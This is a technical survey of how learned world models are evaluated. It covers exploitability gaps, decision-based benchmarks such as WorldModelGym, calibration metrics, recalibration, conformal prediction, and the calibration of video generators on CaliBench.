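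The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but does not have to reproduce the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain its success.

Later work suggests that the drawback is the one the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by He, Moerland and colleagues, *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, which found that MuZero's model was accurate on the trajectories it was trained on but generalised poorly to unseen policies. This limits the model's use for planning, which has to evaluate such policies.

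### How planning exploits a model's errors

Planning also makes a model's errors matter more, because a planner picks whatever the model rates highest. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5. With 1,000 plans it will be about 13.2, although the model is just as accurate, because a more thorough search finds larger overestimates. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that better average accuracy does not prevent catastrophic failures at the points an optimiser chooses.

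They propose to measure this with an *exploitability gap*. Let J(π) be the real expected return of a policy and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts for it. If π̂ is the policy that the planner chose with the model's help,

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂).

*Regret* is the return lost by using π̂ instead of the best policy π\*, or J(π\*) − J(π̂). The two are related by adding and subtracting the model's predictions:

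regret = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + XGap.

If π̂ has the highest value of any policy under the model, the middle bracket is zero or negative. Regret is then at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the truly optimal policy, plus the exploitability gap. If the model's value for every policy is within δ of the true value, regret is at most 2δ.

The gap between predicted and actual value can be large without large regret, and the reverse is also possible. In the pump model that confuses the two kinds of wear, the best policy is to replace worn bearings, which is also the best policy in reality. Regret is therefore zero, even though the model overestimates the value of a pump that starts sound by 44.6 − 31.0 = 13.6. The overestimate costs the operator money only if there is another option. If someone offers 40 for the pump, an operator who relies on the model's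 estimate will keep it and lose 9.

Suppose a model is exact except that it predicts no benefit from new bearings. The best policy in that model is to run the pump until it fails. Predicted and real returns are both 13.5, so the gap is zero, but the operator earns 17.5 less than the best policy would in the real environment. This kind of pessimistic error can go unnoticed because the planner avoids the action that would reveal it.

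Yu and colleagues looked for reports of an exploitability gap, which is how far a planner's chosen policy falls short of the performance the model predicted for it, in roughly forty papers on using world models to train, evaluate or supply data to control policies. They found essentially none, although researchers in model-based reinforcement learning have long known of the problem. They counted only the metrics recorded in their tables and did not fully audit every appendix. Most papers reported how well the model predicted recorded data, how well the final policy performed, or both, but neither measures the gap.

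### Scores based on decisions

To show which claims a given test can support, Yu and colleagues arrange existing evaluations on a ladder from L0 to L7.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the output look realistic? | Image and video quality scores |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened in recorded data? | Pixel or latent-state error |
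| L2 Semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by vision-language models |
| L3 Physical plausibility | Does it obey basic physics and geometry? | Tests of object permanence, contact and depth |
| L4 Action controllability | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Comparison of different actions from one starting point |
| L5 Reward and value | Does it predict success and reward? | Reward accuracy, value error |
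| L6 Policy evaluation | Does it rank policies as reality does? | Correlation with real success rates |
| L7 Policy optimisation | Does using it improve decisions? | Gain in real return, regret, exploitability gap |

Yu and colleagues treat L4 as the threshold for a model meant to guide actions, since a model can do well on the first four levels while ignoring the action. The levels are ordered by how directly they bear on decisions, but a model doesn't have to pass one level to do well on the next. A model that produces no images can still do well at L7, for example. Success at L7, the top level, also depends on the planner, the reward model and the training data, so it is hard to attribute to the world model without evidence from L4 to L6.

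Yu and colleagues report that the benchmark WorldArena scored models on sixteen measures of video quality, which belong to the lower levels, and on usefulness for robot control, which belongs to the upper levels, and that the two rankings differed. They recommend that developers declare the task, policies, actions, horizon and intended use before choosing a test, and never let good video scores make up for failures at L4 or above.

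Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark that the AI company opened to submissions in 2026, scores a model by the decisions it leads to. Each question starts from a frozen moment in a simulated environment and offers five sequences of actions, four similar ones and one random one. The model receives a short history and predicts the total reward of each sequence. A fixed rule picks the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the real simulator, so it can calculate

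normalised regret = (best return − return of the chosen sequence) / (best return − baseline return).

In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences have true rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the first has a regret of 0, and one that picks the second has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33) = 348/587, or about 0.59. Regret depends only on which sequence the model ranks first, so a model could get all five rewards badly wrong and still have a regret of 0. Reka therefore also reports the error in the predicted rewards.

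Reka's page defines the baseline both as the return of the random sequence and as the worst return. The two definitions agree in the example because the random sequence has the worst return, 33. If one of the similar sequences did worse than the random one, the first definition would allow regret above 1.

The page also describes a score of 1 as "no better than random", which is easy to misread because 1 is the score for picking the menu's random sequence. Choosing blindly among the five sequences would give an average regret of 0.58, slightly better than that of the model that picked 272. A score needs to be compared with this blind-choice average, which differs from menu to menu.

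Reka fixes the candidate sequences in advance, so the test can't show what happens when a planner searches thousands of sequences and can end up choosing the one whose outcome the model overestimates most. The test also runs each chosen sequence to the end without letting the model react to new observations, a limit that Reka acknowledges.

### Other cases where accuracy and usefulness diverge

In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested world models on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a goal in 100 scenes with obstacles. The controller used the model to compare 512 possible flight paths over the next second. It also needed figures for the aircraft's mass and thrust. The researchers kept one trained model fixed and made both figures wrong by 10%, in opposite directions.

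| Mass and thrust figures | Median position error | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.2 cm | 69 |
| Mass too low, thrust too high | 74.7 cm | 17 |
| Mass too high, thrust too low | 61.0 cm | 8 |

Of the two faulty settings, the one with the smaller median error led to fewer successes. The median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are, and a single bad prediction can cause a crash. The setting with smaller errors in the upper tail did succeed more often, so the mismatch is partly due to using the median to summarize error.

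In a second comparison, four different predictors received correct figures. Their median errors ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 cm, but each succeeded in 68 or 69 scenes. This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because the test left little room for a difference. Across eight configurations that included these four, 63 scenes always succeeded and 23 always failed. The least accurate predictor also took longer to reach the goal, with a median of 4.25 seconds compared with 2.75 to 3.20 for the others. When Min and colleagues varied how the system estimated wind, lower position error went with greater success across nine conditions (rank correlation −0.72).

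*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneLife, a method that writes a world model as a set of small programs after a single playthrough of a survival game. Khan and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn a predicted state into the real one. They also checked whether the model gave the real next state a higher probability than 6 to 10 altered versions of it that broke the game's rules.

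| Model | Edits needed | Real state ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 121.5 | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 27.2 | 0.0% |
| PoE-World | 10.6 | 10.8% |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 8.5 | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 8.8 | 18.7% |

PoE-World, an earlier method used as a baseline, needed less than a tenth as many edits as the random model but was barely better at recognising the real next state. Most of a game state stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can avoid most edits by predicting no change. The remaining edits may concern the very events a player cares about. This result is a reason to choose the error measure carefully, but it isn't direct evidence about decisions, because both measures assess prediction.

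*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that simulate an environment in text, using WebShop, a simulated online store, and TextWorld, a text adventure. A simulated WebShop results page can omit the one product the shopper wants and still be nearly identical to the real page. On one common measure of word overlap with the real page, such a page scored 0.96, while a page that omitted only irrelevant products scored 0.80.

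Their alternative, the *Behavior Consistency Reward*, compares how an agent would respond to the two pages. Let a\* be the action that followed the real page s in a log, and ŝ the simulated page. A fixed language model, the reference agent, gives the average log-probability per token, ℓ, of taking that action after each page. The reward is

−| ℓ(a\* | ŝ) − ℓ(a\* | s) |.

This measure is 0 if the simulated page makes the action exactly as likely as the real page does, and it falls if the action becomes less or more likely. An increase matters because a simulator can also make a task too easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the page without the wanted product scored 0.10 and the other page scored 0.76.

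Huang and colleagues then trained simulators with this reward and replayed agents' simulated actions in the real environment. In WebShop, one small agent could solve 29 of the 200 tasks in the real environment. The share of those 29 that it also solved in the replay rose from 34% to 48%, a gain of only four tasks, while the share of exactly correct page predictions stayed at 79%. For GPT-5, the equivalent share of solved tasks rose from 73% to 74%. With one alternative reference agent, the small agent's gain disappeared.

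The clearest improvement was in detecting failure. The weakest agent in TextWorld solved none of its 200 tasks, but the original simulator counted 85 of them (42.5%) as solved. After the new training, the simulator counted 19 (9.5%). When agents used the simulators to look ahead before acting, success rose by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over the original simulator, which Huang and colleagues describe as modest. They trained each simulator only once, so some of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

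### The case for general prediction error

Every decision-based score requires a list of relevant variables, a set of policies, a reward or a reference agent, which general prediction error does not. Each of these is a guess about how people will use the model. If the guess is wrong, or the task changes, the score may no longer mean anything. The pump model that was perfect for an operator who never replaced bearings was off by 13.6 once the operator started replacing them.

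A model of how the environment works does not depend on a particular goal. Khan and colleagues make this argument for OneLife, which learns without any goal or reward and can in principle support planning for whatever goal comes later. The value-equivalence results also support it, since a model that has to serve every policy and every value function has to be correct about everything. The more varied or unpredictable a model's future uses are, the closer the aim of predicting accurately comes to the aim of supporting good decisions.

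Predicting variables that seem irrelevant also has practical value. In the gridworld, the network that dropped these variables did far worse than the ones that kept them, and the attempt to learn from data which variables were relevant failed. General prediction error is often the only measure available before anyone knows which variables will matter.

The main weakness of a single average prediction error is that it discards information about where the errors are. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the error for each part of the state and separately checking the events that decide the outcome, such as picking up the key. Someone with a new task can then reweight the same measurements without testing the model again.

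## How is the calibration of a world model measured?

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of a 20% chance of failure was right, so every definition of calibration applies to a group of forecasts. The definitions differ in which forecasts they group.

For a yes-or-no event, the group is all the cases that received the same probability. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p̂ be the model's forecast. Calibration requires

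P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p that the model uses.

For a continuous outcome, such as the position of a robot's arm, the forecast is a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, require that

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

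The 90% intervals of a calibrated world model contain 90% of outcomes. This share is calculated over all forecasts together, so intervals that are too wide in some situations can offset intervals that are too narrow in others.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter standard for forecasts over several classes, called *distribution calibration*. Among all cases given the same list of probabilities, the frequency of every outcome must match its listed probability. Checking this takes a great deal of data because each possible forecast needs its own sample of outcomes. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts for the pump's four conditions and 92,378 for a system with ten. In practice, people mostly check one event at a time, but a model that passes the check for "failed" may still divide the remaining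 probability wrongly among the other three conditions.

### Chance and ignorance

If a worn pump fails with probability 0.2, watching more pumps doesn't change that probability, but an estimate of it from only five pumps is uncertain. Researchers call the environment's own randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the environment, and is the only one of the two that more data reduces.

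The usual way to estimate ignorance is to train an ensemble, which is several versions of a model with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, the members tend to give similar predictions. Where data are sparse, each fills the gap in its own way. If member i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the variance of the pooled forecast is

average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

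The average of the members' variances σᵢ² estimates the environment's randomness, and the variance of their means μᵢ estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. Suppose five members each use five runs to estimate the chance that a worn pump fails, and get 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The pooled forecast of 0.2 has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.144 counts as randomness and 0.016 as uncertainty due to limited data. After thousands of runs, the members would agree and nearly all of the 0.16 would count as randomness.

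Agreement among the ensemble members doesn't mean that a situation is safe. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that no general result guarantees that low model uncertainty goes with low risk, and a worn pump that has been thoroughly studied still fails one time in five.

Agreement doesn't mean the members are right, either. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, stresses that disagreement can't reveal an inadequacy all members share. If every member receives only the observation "worn", every member learns that a new bearing works with probability 0.45. Their disagreement is zero, so the uncertainty looks like chance, although it comes from an observation that doesn't distinguish bearings from seals.

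### The measures

A *reliability diagram* sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of cases in which the event happened. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |oₖ − pₖ|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the n cases, pₖ is its average forecast and oₖ is the observed frequency.

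ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose half the pumps get a forecast of 0.12 but fail 18% of the time, and the other half get 0.18 but fail 12% of the time. With one bin from 0.1 to 0.2, the errors cancel and ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.15 raises it to 0.06. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE, because each holds few cases and chance alone produces a gap between the forecasts and the observed failure rate. For a perfect model's forecasts of around 0.2, the average gap is about 0.06 with 25 cases per bin and 0.006 with 2,500. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the bins and the sample size.

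For continuous outcomes, the counterpart of the reliability diagram is a histogram of the *probability integral transform* (PIT). The PIT is F(y), the model's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the actual outcome y. If the model is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were too wide, and a slope indicates a bias in one direction.

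When an ensemble of models predicts continuous quantities, a quicker check is to compare its spread with its error. Singh divides the mean absolute error by the mean predicted standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread is right, this ratio is 0.80 and 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. A higher ratio means the spread is too small.

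Scoring rules judge each forecast against its outcome and then average. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is (p̂ − Y)², so 0 is perfect. The *log score* is −log of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is the log-likelihood from earlier with its sign reversed. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every threshold x. It has the same units as the outcome and gives credit for near misses. In the earlier example, the environment adds or subtracts 1 at random. A model that adds or subtracts 1.01 instead has an infinite log score, but its CRPS is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for a perfect model. A model that adds or subtracts 50 has a CRPS of 25.

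### Why some scores reward honest forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster who believes in a distribution gets the best expected score by reporting exactly that distribution. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. For the Brier score, this takes one line. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

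(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. The log score is strictly proper too, and so is the CRPS, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

The absolute error |p − Y| isn't proper, because it rewards false certainty. If the true chance is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected error of 0.32, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of only 0.2.

Singh found a similar fault in a working system, the Robotic World Model, which predicts the joint and body readings of a four-legged robot. Its uncertainty-aware version has five ensemble members, each of which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The released code draws a random value from this distribution and trains on its squared error, which has an expected value of (μ − y)² + σ². This loss is always lowest at σ = 0, so training pushes σ towards zero however noisy the data are. In the released model, the predicted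 σ was about 1,800 times smaller than the one-step error. The same output layer recovered the true noise level almost exactly when Singh trained it with log-likelihood on synthetic data.

A forecaster can lower its calibration error by giving probabilities it knows are wrong. Suppose a forecaster has given 100 pumps a 20% chance of failing and 30 have failed. The forecaster then gives 20% to the next 50 sound pumps, despite knowing that sound pumps never fail in the next period. Now 30 of 150 pumps have failed, exactly 20%, so the calibration error is zero. Under the Brier score, each of the 50 dishonest forecasts adds a penalty of 0.04, while honest forecasts of zero would add none.

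A simpler trick is to predict the overall frequency for every case. A model can do this by accident because it has merged states.

### A calibrated model that merges two faults

The pump model that merges bad bearings and bad seals into "worn" is such a case. If the two faults are equally common, it predicts a 0.45 chance that a new bearing will fix a worn pump, although the true chance is 0.9 for a bad bearing and 0 for a bad seal. Since 45% of these repairs succeed, the model's reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero with any choice of bins.

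The Brier score does register the difference. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. If group k contains the cases that received forecast pₖ, and o is the overall frequency of the event,

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is miscalibration. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the forecasts separate cases whose outcome frequencies differ, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on how common the event is.

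For repairs, the last term is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The merged model has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2475. A model that separates the faults and gets both probabilities right has a resolution of ½(0.9 − 0.45)² + ½(0 − 0.45)² = 0.2025, so its score is 0.045. The table also includes two models that separate the faults but get the probabilities slightly wrong.

| Model | Forecast, bad bearing | Forecast, bad seal | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
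|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.69 |
| Separate, exact | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Separate, hesitant | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Separate, overconfident | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 | infinite |

The merged model ties for first on calibration error alone, ahead of two far more informative models. The table also shows a limit of proper scores, which all rank the best possible forecast first but can rank other forecasts differently. The overconfident model does better than the hesitant one on the Brier score but worse on the log score.

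Neither calibration nor a poor Brier score can show by itself that a model has wrongly merged states. If repairs really did succeed 45% of the time for every worn pump, a perfect model would also score 0.2475. Detecting the merge requires comparing the model with one that separates the faults, or with records of which part was at fault.

The same thing happens with continuous outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts. For each one, a mean μ was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome varied around μ with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ. A "climatological" forecaster always predicted a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which treats every state of the atmosphere as one. Both had flat PIT histograms, as did two other forecasters with deliberate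 errors. The expected CRPS does distinguish the ideal forecaster (0.56) from the climatological one (0.80).

Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the *sharpest* forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts. A model that always predicts a probability of 0 or 1 is as sharp as possible, even when its predictions are wrong.

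### Why one-step calibration does not carry over to rollouts

The merged pump model is calibrated for the first repair. In a rollout with two repairs in a row, it predicts that the pump will be sound with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.70. The true probability is 0.495, because a second new bearing fixes few of the pumps that the first one didn't fix. After five repairs, the model predicts 0.95 and the true probability is 0.50. The one-step test covered a population with equal numbers of both faults, but the first repair changes that mix.

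Errors that repeat from step to step cause a related problem. Suppose a cart moves the same distance in every period of a run, and that distance varies across runs according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that ignores the history predicts each move with this distribution, so it is calibrated at every step. But its rollouts draw a new distance each period, and the draws partly cancel. After 25 periods, it predicts a standard deviation of 5 for the cart's final position, while the real one is 25. Only 16% of runs end within one predicted standard deviation of the mean, instead of 68%.

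In Singh's tests of the released Robotic World Model, the ensemble's disagreement was already too small after one step, when 16% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The decline came partly from the code feeding the members' average prediction back to all of them, so their disagreement at step 100 reflects one step of uncertainty and none of the accumulated error. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share to 33%. Disagreement still had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over the 100 steps, so it ranked errors well. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

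For models that predict latent states, disagreement between ensemble members may not even rank the errors of long rollouts correctly. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. They ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared them with the results of the same actions in the real simulator. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon dropped to the level seen for familiar ones, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that rollouts drift towards regions that are well represented in the training data, where the ensemble members agree even if the real body would be elsewhere. The evidence for this drift is weaker than for the other results, because it comes from visual inspection of a few rollouts. The models also systematically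 overestimated reward in these rollouts, which can lead a planner to choose poor actions.

### Recalibration

If forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, one can correct them without retraining the model. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues for continuous outcomes works as follows:

1. Set aside cases that the model was not trained on.
2. For each case, compute the PIT value F(y).
3. For each level p, find the share of these values that are at most p. Call it R(p).
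4. Fit a smooth or stepwise increasing curve to R.
5. For new cases, replace each predicted probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as 80%. In tests with two kinds of model on eight standard datasets, recalibration reduced the calibration error in 14 of the 16 combinations.

The correction depends only on the stated probability, so it can't restore a distinction that the model has lost. The merged pump model gives 0.45 to both faults, so their corrected probabilities are also equal.

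*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds this step to the training loop. The agent acts, adds the results to its data, retrains its model on one part of the data, recalibrates it on the rest, and plans with the corrected model. On a simulated running robot, the agent needed half as many samples as the leading method of the time. In a stock-control task based on sales at an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, the total of spoiled and missing items fell by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, although the paper's text gives 14%. The planner had been ordering too little. With recalibrated demand forecasts, it wasted more than twice as much food but ran short about half as often.

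Malik and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on the states a policy visits in the long run gives the correct value for that policy, averaged over those states. A model that ignores the current state and action, and always predicts the long-run frequencies of the next state, satisfies this condition and gets the average value exactly right. But in that model no action affects the next state, so it can't help anyone find a better policy.

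*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a calibrated model in its proofs and suggests one-step recalibration for neural networks. Singh's results show that one-step recalibration isn't enough for rollouts, because the correction needed grows with the number of steps. To make 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation, the released model's spread had to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps.

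A separate factor for each horizon fixed the released model's 68% intervals. Its nominal 95% intervals still covered only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. For models tested on unseen episodes, the factors fixed only 72 of 180 combinations of episode, model and horizon, although the average over all 180 was close to the target.

### Conformal prediction

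*Conformal prediction* produces a set of outcomes that contains the real one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than correcting the whole distribution. A score measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction, for instance by the distance between them. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among n cases not used in training, where α is the permitted rate of misses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

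The guarantee holds if the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. This is true however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the method to set the threshold for a world model's predicted chance of a spill above which a robot switches to a fallback controller.

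The guarantee has several limits:

- It holds on average over cases. In a fleet where 95% of pumps are sound, the set "sound or worn bearing" covers 95% of outcomes for a sound pump that runs. Even if the sets for worn pumps always missed, overall coverage would still be just above 90%.
- It also averages over calibration samples. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that someone who sets the threshold once and keeps it gets a coverage that depends on the sample. With 99 cases, it typically varies by about three percentage points around 90%.
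- Successive steps of a rollout are not exchangeable. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the crude remedy of dividing the permitted misses among the steps. To cover all of a 20-step trajectory with probability 90%, each step then needs 99.5% coverage, which takes at least 199 calibration trajectories and gives wide sets. Scoring each trajectory as a whole gives tighter ones.
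- A set gives no probabilities to the outcomes inside it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) counts such sets and predictive distributions among the kinds of uncertainty that can't stand in for each other.

For planning, the most serious problem is that a new policy leads to new situations. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how this affects the calibration of a world model that predicts image features for a robot arm. They kept the model fixed and drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones. Prediction sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%.

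The remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more often its state and action occur under the new policy than under the old one. Coverage returned to 91.0% with the exact weights and to 90.9% with weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell the two policies' cases apart. Mittal and Gupta prove that errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of situations that the weights imply and the real one.

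This test was favourable because both groups came from the same 192 recorded transitions, and the difference between them depended only on one known quantity, the size of the movement. Even so, the weighting reduced 500 calibration cases to the equivalent of 73. If a new policy takes actions that the old one never took, weighting cannot help, because the calibration data contain no examples of those actions.

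### Calibration for a particular decision

Distribution calibration takes too much data, and checks on single events may miss what matters to the user. Zhao and colleagues propose *decision calibration* as a compromise. It requires that a given set of decision-makers can't tell the predicted distribution from the true one by their losses. If a decision-maker picks the action a that looks best under the forecast and then suffers a loss ℓ(a, Y), the condition is

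E[ℓ(a, Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(a, Y)],

where Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the model's forecast and Y is the real one. For all possible decision-makers together, this is the same as distribution calibration. For decision-makers with a limited number of actions, the data required grow only polynomially with the number of actions and classes, rather than exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on image classification, including skin lesions, and not on world models.

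Decision calibration protects users from surprises, but it doesn't give them the best decisions. Suppose a new bearing costs 1 and a successful repair is worth 3. An operator with the merged pump model expects to gain 0.45 × 3 − 1 = 0.35 per worn pump, so they replace every bearing and gain that amount on average. With a model that separates the faults, the operator would replace only the bad bearings and gain 0.85.

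## How well calibrated are current world models?

Learned weather models now produce probabilities that are roughly right on average, but video generators mostly do not, even for dice, cards and roulette. The evidence on video comes from *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine scenes with known odds. Each scene, such as a die about to roll across a wooden box, consists of a starting image and a text prompt. The researchers generated 32 videos of each scene with each of six leading video models, changing only the random seed.

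Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, labeled the outcome of each video three times. The majority label matched a person's label on 152 of 162 videos (93.8%). Agreement was lowest for playing cards, at 15 of 18.

### Why a perfect model scores above zero

The benchmark scores each model on two measures. The first, *scorability* (ρ), is the share of videos with a readable outcome. A video fails if, for example, a second ball appears or a pendulum's rods bend. The second is the total variation distance between the outcome frequencies observed in the readable videos and the known odds.

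This distance is biased upwards in small samples. In 32 tosses, a fair coin lands heads exactly 16 times only 14% of the time, and an imbalance in either direction counts as error. A fair die can't score zero at all, because 32 isn't divisible by six. If n videos are readable, outcome i has true probability pᵢ and Xᵢ videos show it, a perfect model's expected distance is

(1/2n) Σᵢ E|Xᵢ − npᵢ|.

Each term has an exact formula, so this noise floor can be calculated without simulation. It rises with the number of possible outcomes and falls with the number of readable videos. The table shows the floor for 32 readable videos and the range of distances among models with more than three such videos.

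| Scene | Possible outcomes | Noise floor | Measured distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball falling through pegs, photographic | 11 bins, centre most likely (24.6%) | 0.18 | 0.27–0.71 |
| Ball falling through pegs, animated | the same | 0.18 | 0.20–0.75 |
| Ball at a fork | left or right | 0.07 | 0.00–0.25 |
| Person at a T-junction | left or right | 0.07 | 0.02–0.50 |
| Double pendulum | left or right | 0.07 | too few readable |
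| Die | 6 faces | 0.16 | 0.28–0.83 |
| Card | 4 suits | 0.12 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Lottery ball | 20 numbers | 0.32 | 0.40–0.95 |
| Roulette | red and black 18/37 each, green 1/37 | 0.08 | 0.11–0.47 |

The summary score corrects for the floor. For each scene and model, the excess error is

e = (distance − floor) / (1 − floor),

and the score is (1 − ρ) + ρe, so an unreadable video counts as a complete failure. On the lottery scene, ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0 produced 24 readable videos and a distance of 0.40. The floor for 24 videos is 0.35, so the excess is only 0.07 and the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.07, or about 0.30. The average over all nine scenes is the *mean normalised total variation* (mnTV). A perfect model's mnTV averages zero and falls within 0.04 of zero in 95% of simulated tests.

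### Models favour a few outcomes

All six models scored far above that range, from 0.39 for SeeDance-2.0 to 0.65 for Google's Veo 3.1. Sadeghi and colleagues also tested each of the 54 combinations of scene and model for statistically significant miscalibration. Ten had at most three readable videos. Of the other 44, 28 were significantly miscalibrated after a correction for the number of tests.

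The usual fault was *mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the possible outcomes. Veo 3.1 showed the same die face in all 32 videos. On the peg boards, most models sent far too many balls to the centre. No model was best in every scene, and Veo 3.1, the worst overall, had the smallest distance on roulette. In *Introducing CaliBench*, the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, Sadeghi (2026) reports finding no simple rule that predicts calibration from the type of model or scene.

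Part of the bias seems to come from the starting image. The die in it shows a one and a five, the faces most models produced most readily when the prompt asked for a particular face. Five of the six models never produced a six on request. But a model can sometimes draw a face it rarely rolls. SeeDance-2.0 rolled a two in only 3% of ordinary videos, but produced a two in three of five attempts when asked. HappyHorse-1.0, from Alibaba, never produced a two, three, four or six even on request, so it may be unable to draw them. These results are rough because there were only five videos per face for each model.

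*Classifier-free guidance*, a setting that controls how strongly generation favours outputs that fit the prompt, also affects the balance. Higher values push the model towards its most typical outputs. The researchers could change the setting only in NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, where they tested seven values on the die scene, four of which appear here.

| Guidance | Readable videos | Distance from a fair die |
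|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

At the two lowest guidance settings, the distance is no larger than sampling noise alone could produce for a perfect model with that many readable videos. But between a fifth and a third of the videos became unreadable. Someone who wants realistic odds therefore has to generate extra videos and discard the unreadable ones, which works only if a video's readability doesn't depend on its outcome. The distance also didn't rise steadily with guidance, as it was larger at 3.0 (0.34) than at 4.5 (0.26).

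### How much the benchmark can establish

With 32 videos, the significance test reliably detects only large errors. If a model sends extra balls to the centre of a peg board, the true distance has to reach 0.49 before the test detects the error 80% of the time. The threshold is 0.26 for the die and 0.12 for extra greens in roulette. So the 16 combinations that passed may include some that are moderately miscalibrated.

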